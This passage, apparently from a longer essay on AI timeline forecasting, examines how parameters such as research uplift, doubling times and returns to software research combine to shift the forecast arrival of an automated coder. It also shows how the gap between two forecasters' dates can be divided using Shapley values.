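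Forecasters also have to decide whether the hardest tasks will be automated at the same rate as the easy ones. The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter for how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty. If they vary little, AI automates them almost all at once. If there is a long tail of hard tasks, AI can do most of the work for years before it can do all of it. Halstead raised a related worry in August that AI's poor judgment and unreliable alignment already limit uplift, and that the trend could slow if judgment and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill and become the main obstacle.

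Company records give some support to both sides. According to Anthropic, Claude's success rate on its staff's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Anthropic also showed Claude 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked it for a better next step. The best model beat the human choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models did better only about 20% of the time. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that very little of its agents' output was high-level planning, and that more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

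### When research sustains itself

Each improvement in software makes the next one harder to find, but it also improves the AI that looks for it. To see which effect wins, suppose AI does all the research and the number of computers stays fixed. In the equation from the AI Futures Model, software improves at a rate equal to research effort divided by S^β, where S is software efficiency. Better software means more and better AI researchers, so effort grows too, in proportion to S^p. The exponent p is less than 1 because extra researchers duplicate one another's work and have to share the same computers. The growth rate is therefore proportional to

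S^p ÷ S^β = S^(p − β).

Growth speeds up as software improves if p is greater than β, and slows if p is smaller. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research organisation Forethought, combines the two exponents into r = p ÷ β, so the threshold is r = 1. Each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the last.

Davidson and Houlden assume that software has been doubling every three months. In their median case, fully automating research makes progress eight times as fast, so the first doubling takes about 11 days. Their median assumptions imply a p of 0.3. The table shows how long a thousandfold improvement, or ten doublings, would take if r stayed constant.

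| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.37 | 22 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 3.8 months |
| 1.2 | 0.97 | 3.2 months |
| 3.6 | 0.86 | 2.1 months |

Davidson and Houlden's median for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and they think progress is about 60% likely to speed up at first. Over ten doublings, it matters little whether r is just above or just below 1, but a low value matters a lot. In their full model, r falls as software approaches its physical limits, so progress eventually slows even if it speeds up at first.

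The evidence for 1.2 is thin. The calculation starts from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that, in computer vision, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times each time research input doubled. Davidson and Houlden raise this to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields more capable AI, and then to 4 to account for improvements made after the main training run. They then reduce it to 3 because the number of computers would be fixed, to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns probably worsen over time.

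The first adjustment determines the result. It is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggest multiplying by about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. With 1.7 and all the other steps unchanged, r is almost exactly 1. Without the adjustment, it would be 0.6. Two careful people who accept the same measurements could therefore disagree about whether r is above 1.

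The dividing line matters most after the AC, when AI does most of the research. Before then, people and new hardware supply much of the growth in effort, so research doesn't need to sustain itself. If effort grows at a steady rate, software eventually grows at that rate divided by β. For example, if effort grows by 1.6x a year, software growth settles at 1.6x a year when β = 1, the top of Kwa's range, and at about 5x a year when β = 0.3, the bottom. A high β therefore delays the AC by slowing the growth of effective compute, even if progress never stops. This fits Kwa's finding that β is one of the two parameters that most affect his date.

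### A slowdown in computing power

Computing power contributes to progress through both larger training runs and more experiments. In a model from November 2025, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, make it the only thing that contributes. Time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to how much computing power goes into experiments, with ideas getting harder to find. Researchers' labour doesn't appear in the main equations. OpenAI's computing power and its models' time horizons had both grown at steady exponential rates in the years up to 2025, and from this Whitfill and colleagues derive that

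growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of computing power,

where c is a constant. If the growth rate of computing power halves, horizons that used to double every seven months will double every 14.

They tested part of their theory on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same algorithms but differ in size. On logarithmic scales, horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute, levelling off somewhat among the largest models. They call the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

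Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, a 50% time horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, a one-month horizon arrives seven years later than it would if the trend continued. The delay is longer for harder milestones because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins.

Those dates are now outdated. By June 2026 Anthropic was citing a doubling time of about four months and a horizon of at least 16 hours for Mythos Preview. At that pace, the horizon would reach one month (about 167 working hours) around the middle of 2027, before the projected slowdown. The faster pace is also hard to reconcile with the theory's assumption that horizons grow at a constant rate. Either computing power has been growing faster too, or something else has been driving progress.

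Faster growth in research labour could make up for slower growth in computing power. Whitfill and colleagues say that their model rules out a runaway in which AI improves its own software without more hardware, and that it holds only until one begins. In an appendix they add human researchers, and find that halving the growth of computing power then reduces the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But this assumes that OpenAI's research labour grows only through hiring, at 1.6x a year. If the growth of computing power slowed from 4x a year to 2x, their formula implies that effective labour would have to grow nearly 7x a year to compensate. Hiring can't do that, but uplift from AI might come close. If uplift starts at 2x and the gain over 1x doubles every five months, uplift more than triples in the first year and more than quadruples in the second. A forecaster who believes Kokotajlo's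 doubling time should therefore expect a much shorter delay than the model gives, while one who believes METR's survey respondents should expect nearly the full delay.

The slowdown in computing growth has not begun. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or grows 3.3x a year. A slowdown that starts in 2028 can't delay an AC that arrives in November 2027, Kokotajlo's median. It matters more to Lifland's forecast, and most to the late dates in each distribution.

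### The case that code was never the bottleneck

Someone who expects AGI to take decades can accept nearly every uplift figure above. On this view, AI progress is limited by running experiments, not by writing code. A company has to run an idea to find out whether it works, and an idea that works on a small model may fail on a large one, so testing takes computing power and time that more code can't replace. Anthropic gives this as a reason why its own 4x uplift figure doesn't mean 4x progress. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the main bottlenecks, and that computing power may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

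Anthropic's essay contains one of the fullest recent statements of the case that bottlenecks will limit how much AI speeds up research, although Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to be right. The argument is that "overall pace is capped by the parts that haven't sped up", and the company has seen this happen. As AI wrote more code, human review of that code became a bottleneck, and staff now have far more ideas than they can pursue. More data and computing power may be unable to produce the ability to judge which problems are worth working on. Chip factories and power grids take years to expand. Outside the laboratory, AI can't shorten a drug trial that has to follow patients for decades.

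Data could be another limit. Lifland makes a small allowance for it, mainly for cases where AI can't learn well from AI-generated data. Erdil and Barnett, whom Davidson and Houlden cite as sceptics, doubted in 2025 that AI could improve its own software more than about tenfold before progress stopped.

The record so far fits this fairly well. Code output has increased eightfold, but progress hasn't increased nearly as much. When Anthropic followed up early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought, or that a person had specified the approach. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported that as of August 2026 Anthropic still didn't think AI had doubled its pace of progress, though it was less confident of this than before.

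Kwa replies that a bottleneck slows progress but doesn't stop it, especially when the scarce resource is itself growing. If computing power triples every year and has an exponent of 0.45, research effort grows about 1.6x a year even if AI gives no further help. In another of his examples, computing power grows eightfold in two years while labour uplift reaches 3.5x. AI's help alone would then only just double the speed of software research, but the extra computing power would bring the total speedup to about fivefold. His timeline model, in which people remain the bottleneck on every task AI can't do, still puts 99% automation in 2032.

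Anthropic answers the point about judgment by arguing that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which AI already does well. This is plausible for the research AI companies do now, but less convincing if today's methods stop improving and the next advance has to come from a new idea. Anthropic admits that it is unclear whether current methods can give AI that kind of judgment.

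The two sides disagree more about what follows the AC than about the AC itself. A sceptic can express much of their case by setting a low labour exponent in Greenblatt's formula. A 20x labour uplift only about doubles the speed of overall progress if the exponent is 0.3, but nearly quadruples it if the exponent is 0.55. Slow drug trials and power grids also don't delay the AC directly, because it is defined only by what AI can do inside one company. They could delay it indirectly if slow adoption left AI companies without the revenue to keep buying computers.

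## Changing several parameters at once

Someone who thinks AI gives coders little help today will often also expect that help to grow slowly, and expect the AC to need a great deal of it. A forecaster has to change several parameters together to see what this outlook implies. The result usually differs from the sum of the separate changes.

The simple uplift model that the AI Futures Project published in August 2026 is small enough to show why. It gives the wait for the AC as

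T = d × log₂[(U_AC − 1) ÷ (U_0 − 1)],

where U_0 is uplift today, U_AC is uplift at the AC, and d is the doubling time of the gain in months. With Kokotajlo's medians of 2x, 20x and five months, the wait is 21.2 months, which puts the AC in May 2028.

Changing one parameter at a time gives these waits:

| Parameter | Optimistic setting | Months to the AC | Pessimistic setting | Months to the AC |
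|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uplift today, U_0 | 4x | 13.3 | 1.2x | 32.8 |
| Doubling time, d | 3.5 months | 14.9 | 8 months | 34.0 |
| Uplift at the AC, U_AC | 10x | 15.8 | 32x | 24.8 |

The eight-month doubling time and the 10x threshold are illustrative, and the other four settings are published figures from earlier sections. All of these values can go out of date, and the AI Futures Project posted another update on 10 November, but the same arithmetic applies to newer values.

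### Why the separate effects don't add up

With all three parameters at their optimistic settings, the wait is 5.5 months and the AC arrives around the end of January 2027. With all three at their pessimistic settings, the wait is 58.2 months and the AC arrives in June 2031. Adding the separate shifts to 21.2 months would have given 1.6 and 49.1 months. Because the parameters interact, both dates are later than addition would give, by about four months in the optimistic case and nine in the pessimistic one.

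The size of the interaction follows from the formula. Let n be the number of doublings left, so that T = d × n. If d changes by Δd and n changes by Δn, the new wait is

(d + Δd)(n + Δn) = dn + nΔd + dΔn + ΔdΔn.

The one-at-a-time results include the two middle terms but omit the last. In the pessimistic case, the doubling time rises by 3 months and the number of doublings by 3.03, so the missing term is 9.1 months. It arises because each of the three extra doublings takes eight months rather than the five months assumed in the one-at-a-time calculation. In the optimistic case, both changes are negative (−1.5 months and −2.66 doublings), so their product is +4.0 months, which reflects that shortening each doubling saves less time when fewer doublings are left.

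Adding separate effects can even give an impossible date. Before the AI Futures Project corrected for one unusually strong model, Anthropic's staff surveys implied a doubling time of about two months. Adding the separate shifts for that doubling time, 4x today and 10x at the AC would put the AC about five months before the forecast date (21.2 − 12.7 − 7.9 − 5.4 = −4.8). Changing all three together in the formula gives a wait of 3.2 months.

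Today's uplift and the uplift at the AC don't interact, because each only adds or removes doublings. At five months per doubling, 1.2x today and 32x at the AC give 36.4 months, exactly what the separate shifts add up to. Two forecasters can therefore add their disagreements about the two uplifts in doublings, and must then multiply the total by the doubling time.

### An interaction that shrinks an effect

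In the pessimistic case above, each change made the others matter more. Changing one time-horizon parameter can instead make the others matter less. Suppose the horizon is one hour today and doubles every 4.5 months. The table compares a requirement of one working year (2,000 hours) with one of 125 working years, using the formula for shrinking doublings from the section on task length.

| Growth in time horizons | Months to 1 year | Months to 125 years | Effect of the higher requirement |
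|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 49 | 81 | 31 months |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 31 | 38 | 7 months |

The higher requirement adds about seven doublings in both rows. In the lower row, those doublings follow eleven progressively shorter ones, so each takes between three and six weeks. A forecaster who expects doublings to get easier can therefore be very unsure about the requirement without being very unsure about the date. Under exponential growth, the same uncertainty about the requirement spreads the date over more than two and a half years.

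Measuring an interaction between two parameters takes four runs: one with neither changed, two with only one changed, and one with both changed. Published results often leave one out. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project gave Kokotajlo's AC dates for his own curve, for an exponential, and for an exponential with four-month doublings, but not for his own curve with four-month doublings. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the four years recovered by the shorter doubling time depends on the exponential.

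### How likely the all-pessimistic case is

The two joint results describe more extreme cases than the individual settings do, so they are a poor guide to the range that the AC will probably fall within. If each pessimistic setting were a 90th percentile, meaning a value with only a 10% chance of something worse, and the parameters were independent, all three would fall in their worst tenth only once in 1,000 cases. The all-pessimistic date would therefore be more extreme than a 90th percentile.

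Setting all three parameters to their pessimistic 90th percentiles gives a date below the 99.9th percentile, because one extreme value can produce an equally late date even when the other two are ordinary. The exact position depends on the distributions. Suppose the three effects are independent and add together, and each follows a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, σ. Each 90th percentile is 1.28σ above its median, so adding them gives 3.84σ. The standard deviation of the total is √3 × σ, which puts its true 90th percentile at 2.22σ. Adding the separate 90th percentiles therefore overstates the spread by a factor of √3, or 1.73, and gives a date at about the 98.7th percentile.

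The factor is largest when the parameters have equal effects. If one parameter causes nearly all the uncertainty, the other two add little to either figure. The factor can be larger with more parameters, and is 2.8 for eight with equal effects.

The uplift formula multiplies as well as adds, so a small grid is a better guide. Suppose, for illustration, that each parameter independently has a 25% chance of its optimistic setting, a 50% chance of Kokotajlo's value and a 25% chance of its pessimistic setting. The 27 combinations give the following waits in months.

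| Uplift today, uplift at the AC | d = 3.5 | d = 5 | d = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4x, 10x | 5.5 | 7.9 | 12.7 |
| 4x, 20x | 9.3 | 13.3 | 21.3 |
| 4x, 32x | 11.8 | 16.8 | 27.0 |
| 2x, 10x | 11.1 | 15.8 | 25.4 |
| 2x, 20x | 14.9 | 21.2 | 34.0 |
| 2x, 32x | 17.3 | 24.8 | 39.6 |
| 1.2x, 10x | 19.2 | 27.5 | 43.9 |
| 1.2x, 20x | 23.0 | 32.8 | 52.6 |
| 1.2x, 32x | 25.5 | 36.4 | 58.2 |

Sorting the 27 waits from shortest to longest and adding up their probabilities gives the percentiles. The 10% date is 11.1 months away, the median is 21.2 months away, and the 90% date is 36.4 months away, in August 2029. The all-pessimistic case is nearly two years later than the 90% date and has a probability of 1 in 64.

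Kwa concludes that a date after 2036 would need both slow automation and steeply diminishing returns. Estimating the chance of such a date by multiplying the chances of an extreme value of each would be a similar mistake, since somewhat less extreme values of both could also produce one. If his distributions peak in the middle of their ranges, β has about a 4% chance of exceeding 0.9. Multiplying that by the 10% chance that automation slowness exceeds 3.6 gives 0.4%, which is too low.

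### What correlation changes

Those calculations assumed that the parameters were independent. If all three parameters in the grid moved together, only three cases would remain: 5.5 months with a 25% chance, 21.2 months with a 50% chance, and 58.2 months with a 25% chance. The median would stay at 21.2 months, but the 90% date would rise from 36.4 months to 58.2.

Correlation can also cancel a disagreement, so two people who differ sharply on both uplift and doubling time could still forecast nearly the same date. Suppose low uplift today goes with fast growth, perhaps because AI only recently became useful. Then an uplift of 1.2x with a doubling time of 3.5 months gives 23.0 months, and 4x with a doubling time of eight months gives 21.3 months.

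Anthropic's surveys show how estimates of uplift and its doubling time can be correlated when both come from the same evidence. The surveys put uplift at 1.25x in September 2025 and 4x seven months later, so the gain over 1x doubled about every two months. If the earlier figure was right but the later one should have been 2x, the gain doubled only twice, or once every 3.5 months. If the later figure should have been 1.5x, the gain doubled once in seven months. Counting from the later survey, the wait for a 20x AC would be 15 months with the 2x figure and 37 months with the 1.5x figure. Lowering uplift from 2x to 1.5x while keeping the doubling time at 3.5 months would have added only 3.5 months to the wait.

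A different error would leave the parameters independent. If staff exaggerated the gain by the same proportion in both surveys, the estimate of its level would be wrong but the estimate of its doubling time would be right. The forecaster therefore has to decide which kind of error the surveys contain before choosing a correlation.

METR's note on Kwa's model describes another source of correlation. Kwa draws labour's share of research and the combined returns to labour and computing power independently, then calculates the two exponents from them, so the exponents are not independent of each other. Labour's exponent can be as high as 0.35 and computing power's as high as 0.88, but setting both to these optimistic values would give combined returns of 1.23, which Kwa rules out by capping combined returns at 1.

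In the AI Futures Model, early arrival of the AC tends to go with a fast takeoff, meaning rapid progress afterwards, because the model links progress in coding to progress in research taste and because some parameters strengthen the effects of automation both before and after the AC arrives. The AI Futures Project found that in 17% of all its December 2025 simulations, and in 35% of those that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, research taste alone would have sped up progress at least as much as in the group's earlier model.

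The correlation matters to anyone planning for both events. If a tenth of simulations had an early superhuman coder, 3.5% of all simulations would have both the early coder and that kind of takeoff, about twice the share expected if the two were independent. Kokotajlo wasn't sure the correlation was right. He reasoned that if the AC arrives late, companies will have built up so much computing power that takeoff could be extremely fast.

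Halstead adjusted the arrival date while keeping the model's correlations. He lowered the model's chance of an AC from 70% to 60% by January 2030, and from nearly 90% to 80% by January 2035, then reweighted the simulations to match. If the weights are set by broad time period, each run with an AC before 2030 counts as about 0.86 of a run, those from 2030 to 2035 stay roughly unchanged, and later ones count about twice. Dates for later milestones then shift consistently with the AC date.

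Adjusting milestones separately can produce odd results. A reader of the August update asked the AI Futures Project why Kokotajlo's median for the SAR was December 2028 when his median for an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was November 2028. The SAR's median can't be the later one if the SAR always comes first.

### The median-parameter date and the median date

The date calculated from median parameter values sometimes differs significantly from the median date, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In the grid, both happen to be 21.2 months, but they differ if the probabilities are lopsided.

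Suppose each parameter has a 5% chance of its optimistic setting, a 50% chance of Kokotajlo's value and a 45% chance of its pessimistic setting. Kokotajlo's value is still the median for each parameter, so running the model with every parameter at its median still gives May 2028. But at least one parameter is likely to be pessimistic, which raises the median wait across simulations to 34.0 months, or June 2029. Setting every parameter to its median can therefore leave out a delay that occurs in most simulations.

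Some parameters don't have a useful median. In the group's 2025 model, the two main curves for time horizons gave dates 20 months apart, and no setting halfway between them represented the forecasters' view.

Kokotajlo's August forecast shows how many dates one person's values can produce.

| Calculation | AC date |
|---|---|
| Simple formula, median parameters | May 2028 |
| Full model with the uplift anchor, median parameters | November 2027 |
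| Full model with the uplift anchor, median of the simulations | October 2027 |
| All-things-considered median | November 2027 |

The two middle dates come from a reader who asked the AI Futures Project why the dates on its web pages differed. The gap was one month for the AC and five months for the SAR (June and November 2028). A larger gap is plausible for the SAR because its date depends on more uncertain parameters, including those for research taste.

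The six-month gap between the simple formula and the full model has a different cause. In the full model, the gain's doubling time shrinks as the automated share of coding approaches 100%, and AI's help with research changes the growth of effective compute. The full model typically reaches the AC at a gain of 32x. To rise from 2x in August 2026 to 32x in November 2027, the gain would have to double about every three months on average, whereas Kokotajlo estimates that it currently doubles every five.

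According to the AI Futures Project, the Guardian, the Independent and others wrongly compared the group's old modal year (the single most likely year) with the date the new model gives with median parameters. They also mistook the website's default settings, which were Lifland's, for Kokotajlo's. Their comparison therefore mixed changes in the statistic and the forecaster with the change in the model. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's own median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030.

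### When the milestone may never arrive

A chance that the milestone never arrives also moves the median later. If that chance is 20%, the median is the 62.5th percentile of arrival dates in the other 80% of cases, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%.

In the original grid, that moves the median from 21.2 months to 24.8. If the chance of never arriving is 40%, the overall median is the 83rd percentile of the cases where arrival happens, or 34.0 months. As the chance of never arriving rises, later percentiles become undefined before the median does, so a forecaster who sees a 20% chance of never arriving can't give a date by which arrival is 90% likely.

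### Random timing with known parameters

A forecaster who knew every parameter might still not know the date. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models AI that does its own research. Improvements arrive at random moments, and each one makes the next arrive sooner on average. If returns to research are high enough, capability in the model becomes infinite in finite time, which the paper calls an explosion. The calculation is mathematical and isn't meant as a forecast.

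In one example, each improvement doubles the software's quality, the first takes 4.5 months on average, and each later one takes about 0.76 times as long as the one before. The average wait for the explosion is 19 months, with a 5% chance that it takes less than 9.7 months and a 5% chance of more than 31.9. The parameters are all known, so the whole range comes from randomness.

Waiting doesn't reduce the relative uncertainty. Once improvements arrive about a month apart, the corresponding range is 2.1 to 7.1 months. This is narrower in months, but the late end is still 3.3 times the early end. The relative uncertainty depends heavily on the size of each improvement. By the formula that Li and colleagues derive, the standard deviation is 37% of the average wait if each improvement is a doubling, but only about 10% if each is a 5% gain.

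The uplift formula leaves out this kind of chance. Suppose the gain doubled in sudden jumps that came at random, five months apart on average. Four jumps would take 20 months on average, with a 10% chance of taking less than 9 months and a 10% chance of taking more than 33. Progress is probably smoother than that, since companies improve their tools between major releases. If ten smaller jumps made up each doubling, the standard deviation of the total time would fall from ten months to about three.

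Uncertainty about parameters has a larger effect in the paper's model. An explosion happens only if r, the measure of returns to research from the previous section, is above 1. Using an illustrative distribution for r, Li and colleagues put the chance of that at 74%. When r is above 1, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance of waiting more than five years. The average wait in these cases is infinite, because values of r barely above 1 lead to very long delays. Including the 26% of cases with no explosion raises the median to about 27 months.

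### The objection to relying on medians

The strongest complaint about medians is that they make a broad forecast sound precise. Many people who hear "January 2030" will assume the forecaster means 2029 to 2031. Lifland gave that median in August, but his 10% and 90% dates were more than 43 years apart. Halstead, whose median is January 2029, gives a 50% chance of an AC before then, a 30% chance between then and January 2035, and a 20% chance that it comes later or never. A government would want a different plan for each case.

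A forecaster can also change their mind without moving the median. In December 2025, Kokotajlo kept the model's median but widened the distribution in both directions, giving AGI a 9% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of not arriving by 2050.

The objection is right about planning, but it doesn't rule out using the median to study why two medians differ. Forecasters should also repeat the measurement at the 10% and 90% dates, because the same dispute can shift those dates much more than it shifts the median. In the grid, changing the doubling time from 3.5 to 8 months while the other parameters vary delays the 10% date by 12 months, the median by 19 and the 90% date by 30.

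### A reporting template

A report on a joint change should include enough detail for readers to repeat the calculation and to tell whether the result is a stress test or a probability estimate. The right-hand column shows the template filled in for the uplift example.

| What to report | Entry for the uplift example |
|---|---|
| Milestone and conditions | AC, with development as fast as is technically feasible |
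| Model and date of inputs | Three-parameter uplift formula, August 2026 |
| Central values | 2x today, doubling every 5 months, 20x at the AC |
| Median-parameter date | 21.2 months, May 2028 |
| Optimistic settings and their source | 4x and 3.5 months (published), 10x (illustrative) |
| Pessimistic settings and their source | 1.2x and 32x (published), 8 months (illustrative) |
| One-at-a-time results | U_0: 13.3 to 32.8 months; d: 14.9 to 34.0; U_AC: 15.8 to 24.8 |
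| Joint results | 5.5 months all optimistic, 58.2 all pessimistic |
| Interaction | +4.0 months all optimistic, +9.1 all pessimistic |
| Probabilities and correlations | 25%, 50% and 25% for each parameter, independent |
| 10%, 50% and 90% dates | 11.1, 21.2 and 36.4 months |
| Chance of never arriving | None assumed; 20% would move the median to 24.8 months |
| Random timing | Not included |
| Adjustments outside the model | None |

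## Dividing the gap between two forecasts

Two forecasters who use the same model can divide the gap between their dates among the parameters they disagree about. They run the model with the first forecaster's values, then replace the disputed values with the second forecaster's one at a time, rerunning the model after each change. The last run gives the second forecaster's date. The change in the date at each step is that parameter's share of the gap, at least for that order of replacement.

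In April 2026, a reader of the AI Futures Project's update asked why Lifland's forecast differed from Kokotajlo's. Lifland divided the gap between the two forecasts, starting from Kokotajlo's median parameters.

| Step | AC date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's median parameters | June 2028 | |
| Current doubling time: 4 months to 4.5 | October 2028 | +4 months |
| Horizon an AC needs: 1 year to 125 | December 2029 | +14 months |
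| All other parameters: Lifland's medians | November 2029 | −1 month |

Changing two of the model's 33 parameters moves the forecast date by more than the 17-month gap. Lifland didn't replace the others one by one, so the last row is the difference between his second result and the date his own parameters give. That difference doesn't prove that the two men agree about the other 31 parameters, because one disagreement could delay the AC by a year while another brings it forward by 13 months.

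The four months attributed to the doubling time are close to what a simple calculation gives. A doubling time of 4.5 months is 12.5% longer than one of 4, and 12.5% of the 26 months from April 2026 to June 2028 is a little over three months. Lifland thought Kokotajlo gave slightly less weight to a partial return to the older, slower trend.

Changing the required horizon added only 14 months, whereas it would have added 31 under steady exponential growth. Both men expect doublings to get easier, and in the model AI also speeds up research as it improves, so these late doublings take about two months each. The number of months attributed to a disputed parameter therefore also depends on the values both men agree on.

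They also depend on the milestone. For the time from the AC to superintelligence, Lifland named a different parameter as the main source of disagreement, the rate at which AI's research taste improves with effective compute. Kokotajlo's median for this rate was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. Putting 2.1 into Kokotajlo's settings lengthened the time from the AC to superintelligence from 1 year to 1.75 years. The table for the AC doesn't include these nine months, so anyone comparing dates for superintelligence would have to add them. By August the difference between the two values had shrunk a little, because an unpublished evaluation of research taste had led Lifland to raise his to 2.3, according to Lifland and colleagues.

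### How the order changes the shares

Suppose Ana and Ben both use the three-parameter uplift formula and both put uplift at the AC at 20x. Ana thinks uplift is 2x today and that the gain doubles every five months. Ben thinks it is 1.2x and that the gain doubles every eight. The formula gives these waits in months:

| Doubling time | Uplift today 2x | Uplift today 1.2x |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | 21.2 (Ana) | 32.8 |
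| 8 months | 34.0 | 52.6 (Ben) |

Their forecasts are 31.3 months apart. If we start from Ana's values and replace the doubling time first, the forecast moves by 12.7 months, and replacing today's uplift then adds 18.6, so uplift looks like the main disagreement. In the other order, uplift adds 11.6 months and the doubling time adds 19.7, so the doubling time looks like the main one. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the two parameters interact, and the 7.0 months from that interaction are counted toward whichever parameter is replaced second.

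A way out is to try every order and average the results. This average is called the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who devised it for dividing a group's winnings among its members. For k disputed parameters,

share of parameter i = average, over all k! orders, of (date just after replacing i − date just before).

Ana and Ben's two parameters can be changed in two orders. Averaging each parameter's contribution over both orders attributes (12.7 + 19.7) ÷ 2 = 16.2 months to the doubling time and (11.6 + 18.6) ÷ 2 = 15.1 months to uplift, which add up to the whole gap of 31.3 months. The two disagreements are therefore about equally important, although either order alone would make one look at least six months larger than the other.

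Splitting the interaction equally is a convention, since those seven months exist only because Ana and Ben disagree about both numbers, but the average has a practical meaning. If Ana adopts Ben's doubling time, the gap between them closes by 12.7 months. If Ben adopts Ana's, it closes by 19.7 months. If both adopt the midpoint of 6.5 months, their waits become 27.6 and 42.7 months, and the gap closes by 16.2 months, which is the Shapley value. The match is exact because the formula multiplies the doubling time by the number of doublings. In a more complicated model it would be approximate.

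The first and last figures are worth keeping alongside the average because they show how much closer Ana's and Ben's forecasts would get if they settled one question, depending on who changes their answer.

An exact calculation needs a run for every combination of the two people's values, so the number of runs doubles with each added parameter. Ten parameters need 1,024 runs, which take about 17 minutes at one second per run. All 33 parameters of the AI Futures Model would take more than 270 years. Forecasters can instead use a random sample of the orders in which the parameters can be changed, or first drop the parameters that barely move the date.

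Replacing the parameters in one order, then in the reverse order, and averaging each parameter's two contributions takes even less computation. This gives the exact Shapley value whenever parameters interact only in pairs. If Ben also thinks that the AC needs an uplift of 32x, the gap grows to 37.0 months, and the two orders divide it as follows.

| Parameter | Doubling time first, uplift at the AC last | Reverse order | Average |
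|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 12.7 | 21.8 | 17.3 |
| Uplift today | 18.6 | 11.6 | 15.1 |
| Uplift at the AC | 5.7 | 3.5 | 4.6 |

The new disagreement adds 5.7 months to the gap, but its share is 4.6 months. The other 1.1 months are added to the doubling time's share, because the doubling time now applies to more doublings. The share for today's uplift stays the same because the two uplifts don't interact.

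Lifland's April comparison changed the doubling time first, which lengthened the wait from 26 months to 30, and then the requirement, which lengthened it to 44. The requirement therefore added 14 months and the doubling time 4, and the requirement would probably still add more if the order were reversed. The doubling time multiplied the wait by about 1.15 and the requirement by about 1.47. If those factors stayed the same in the other order, the requirement would add 12 months and the doubling time 6.

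Splitting the gap into factors avoids the problem of order when the wait is a simple product. Ben's wait is 2.47 times Ana's, which splits into 1.6 for the doubling time and 1.55 for the extra doublings, whichever is changed first. But a ratio can make a trivial gap look large. When a reader of the August update pointed out that Lifland's and Kokotajlo's forecasts for expert-level AI had been growing apart as a ratio of the time left, Lifland replied that medians of one day and ten days would have much the same practical implications. He didn't think a difference in months was quite right either, since a one-year gap matters more when the earlier date is close. Most people plan in months and years, so those are probably the better units for a report, as long as it states the order in which the parameters were changed.

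### Five years between two models

The same procedure can explain why one forecaster's date has changed. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project compared its new model with the one behind *AI 2027*, using Lifland's median parameters in both. The date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031.

| Change | Delay | What was different |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter values | About 1 year | Mostly slower growth in time horizons |
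| Effect of early automation | About 2 years | Diminishing returns to research, and less help from AI before the milestone |
| Growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year | Slower growth at the leading company |
| Computing power for experiments | About 1 year | The old model counted only labour |

Three of the five years came from changes to the model's structure. The projections for computing power and staff could count as either structure or parameters, because they are numbers that the model's sliders don't control. New values for ordinary parameters accounted for only about a year, including 0.6 years from 80% time horizons growing more slowly than Lifland's old medians had predicted. The comparison slightly overstates the error in those medians because it ignored Claude Opus 4.5's strong result at 50%.

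The largest item shows how an unstated assumption can outweigh a number that people argue about. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled the speed of software research, software efficiency would grow twice as fast from then on. In the new model, ideas get harder to find as software improves, so if research effort is already growing steadily, doubling it speeds up growth only temporarily. With β at 0.5, software ends up four times as efficient as it would have been, and growth returns to the old rate.

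The other part of that item concerned how uplift grows between today's AI and the superhuman coder. The old model assumed that when effective compute was halfway to the requirement, uplift was halfway to its final value, with both measured on logarithmic scales. If uplift were 1x at the start and 25x at the end, for example, it would be 5x at the midpoint. The new model assumes much less uplift at that stage.

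The total delay also depends on which version of the old model is used as the starting point. The exponential version gave September 2028, which makes the delay 3.25 years instead of five. The team used the faster-than-exponential version because it was the closer match to the new model, in which Lifland's median parameters also make time horizons grow faster than exponentially.

If two people each used one of these models and agreed on every parameter the models share, their forecasts would still differ by about three years, and swapping parameter values would explain none of that gap. The team therefore swapped parts of the model as well, switching on diminishing returns in one run and experiment compute in the next.

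That works only when someone has written both versions down. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes a case where nobody has. The AI Futures Model treats the step from a SAR to AI that matches top experts in virtually every field as one more stage of AI research. People with long timelines usually dispute this and expect progress to wait on things outside the laboratory, such as collecting data in other fields. If one of them entered their own values into the model, the date for expert-level AI might hardly move, because the model has no parameter for this bottleneck. Tadepalli finds the bottleneck plausible but hasn't taken a firm position on it. The bottleneck doesn't affect the AC or the SAR, so the gap between parameters remains a fair measure for those two milestones.

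### What is left after the parameters

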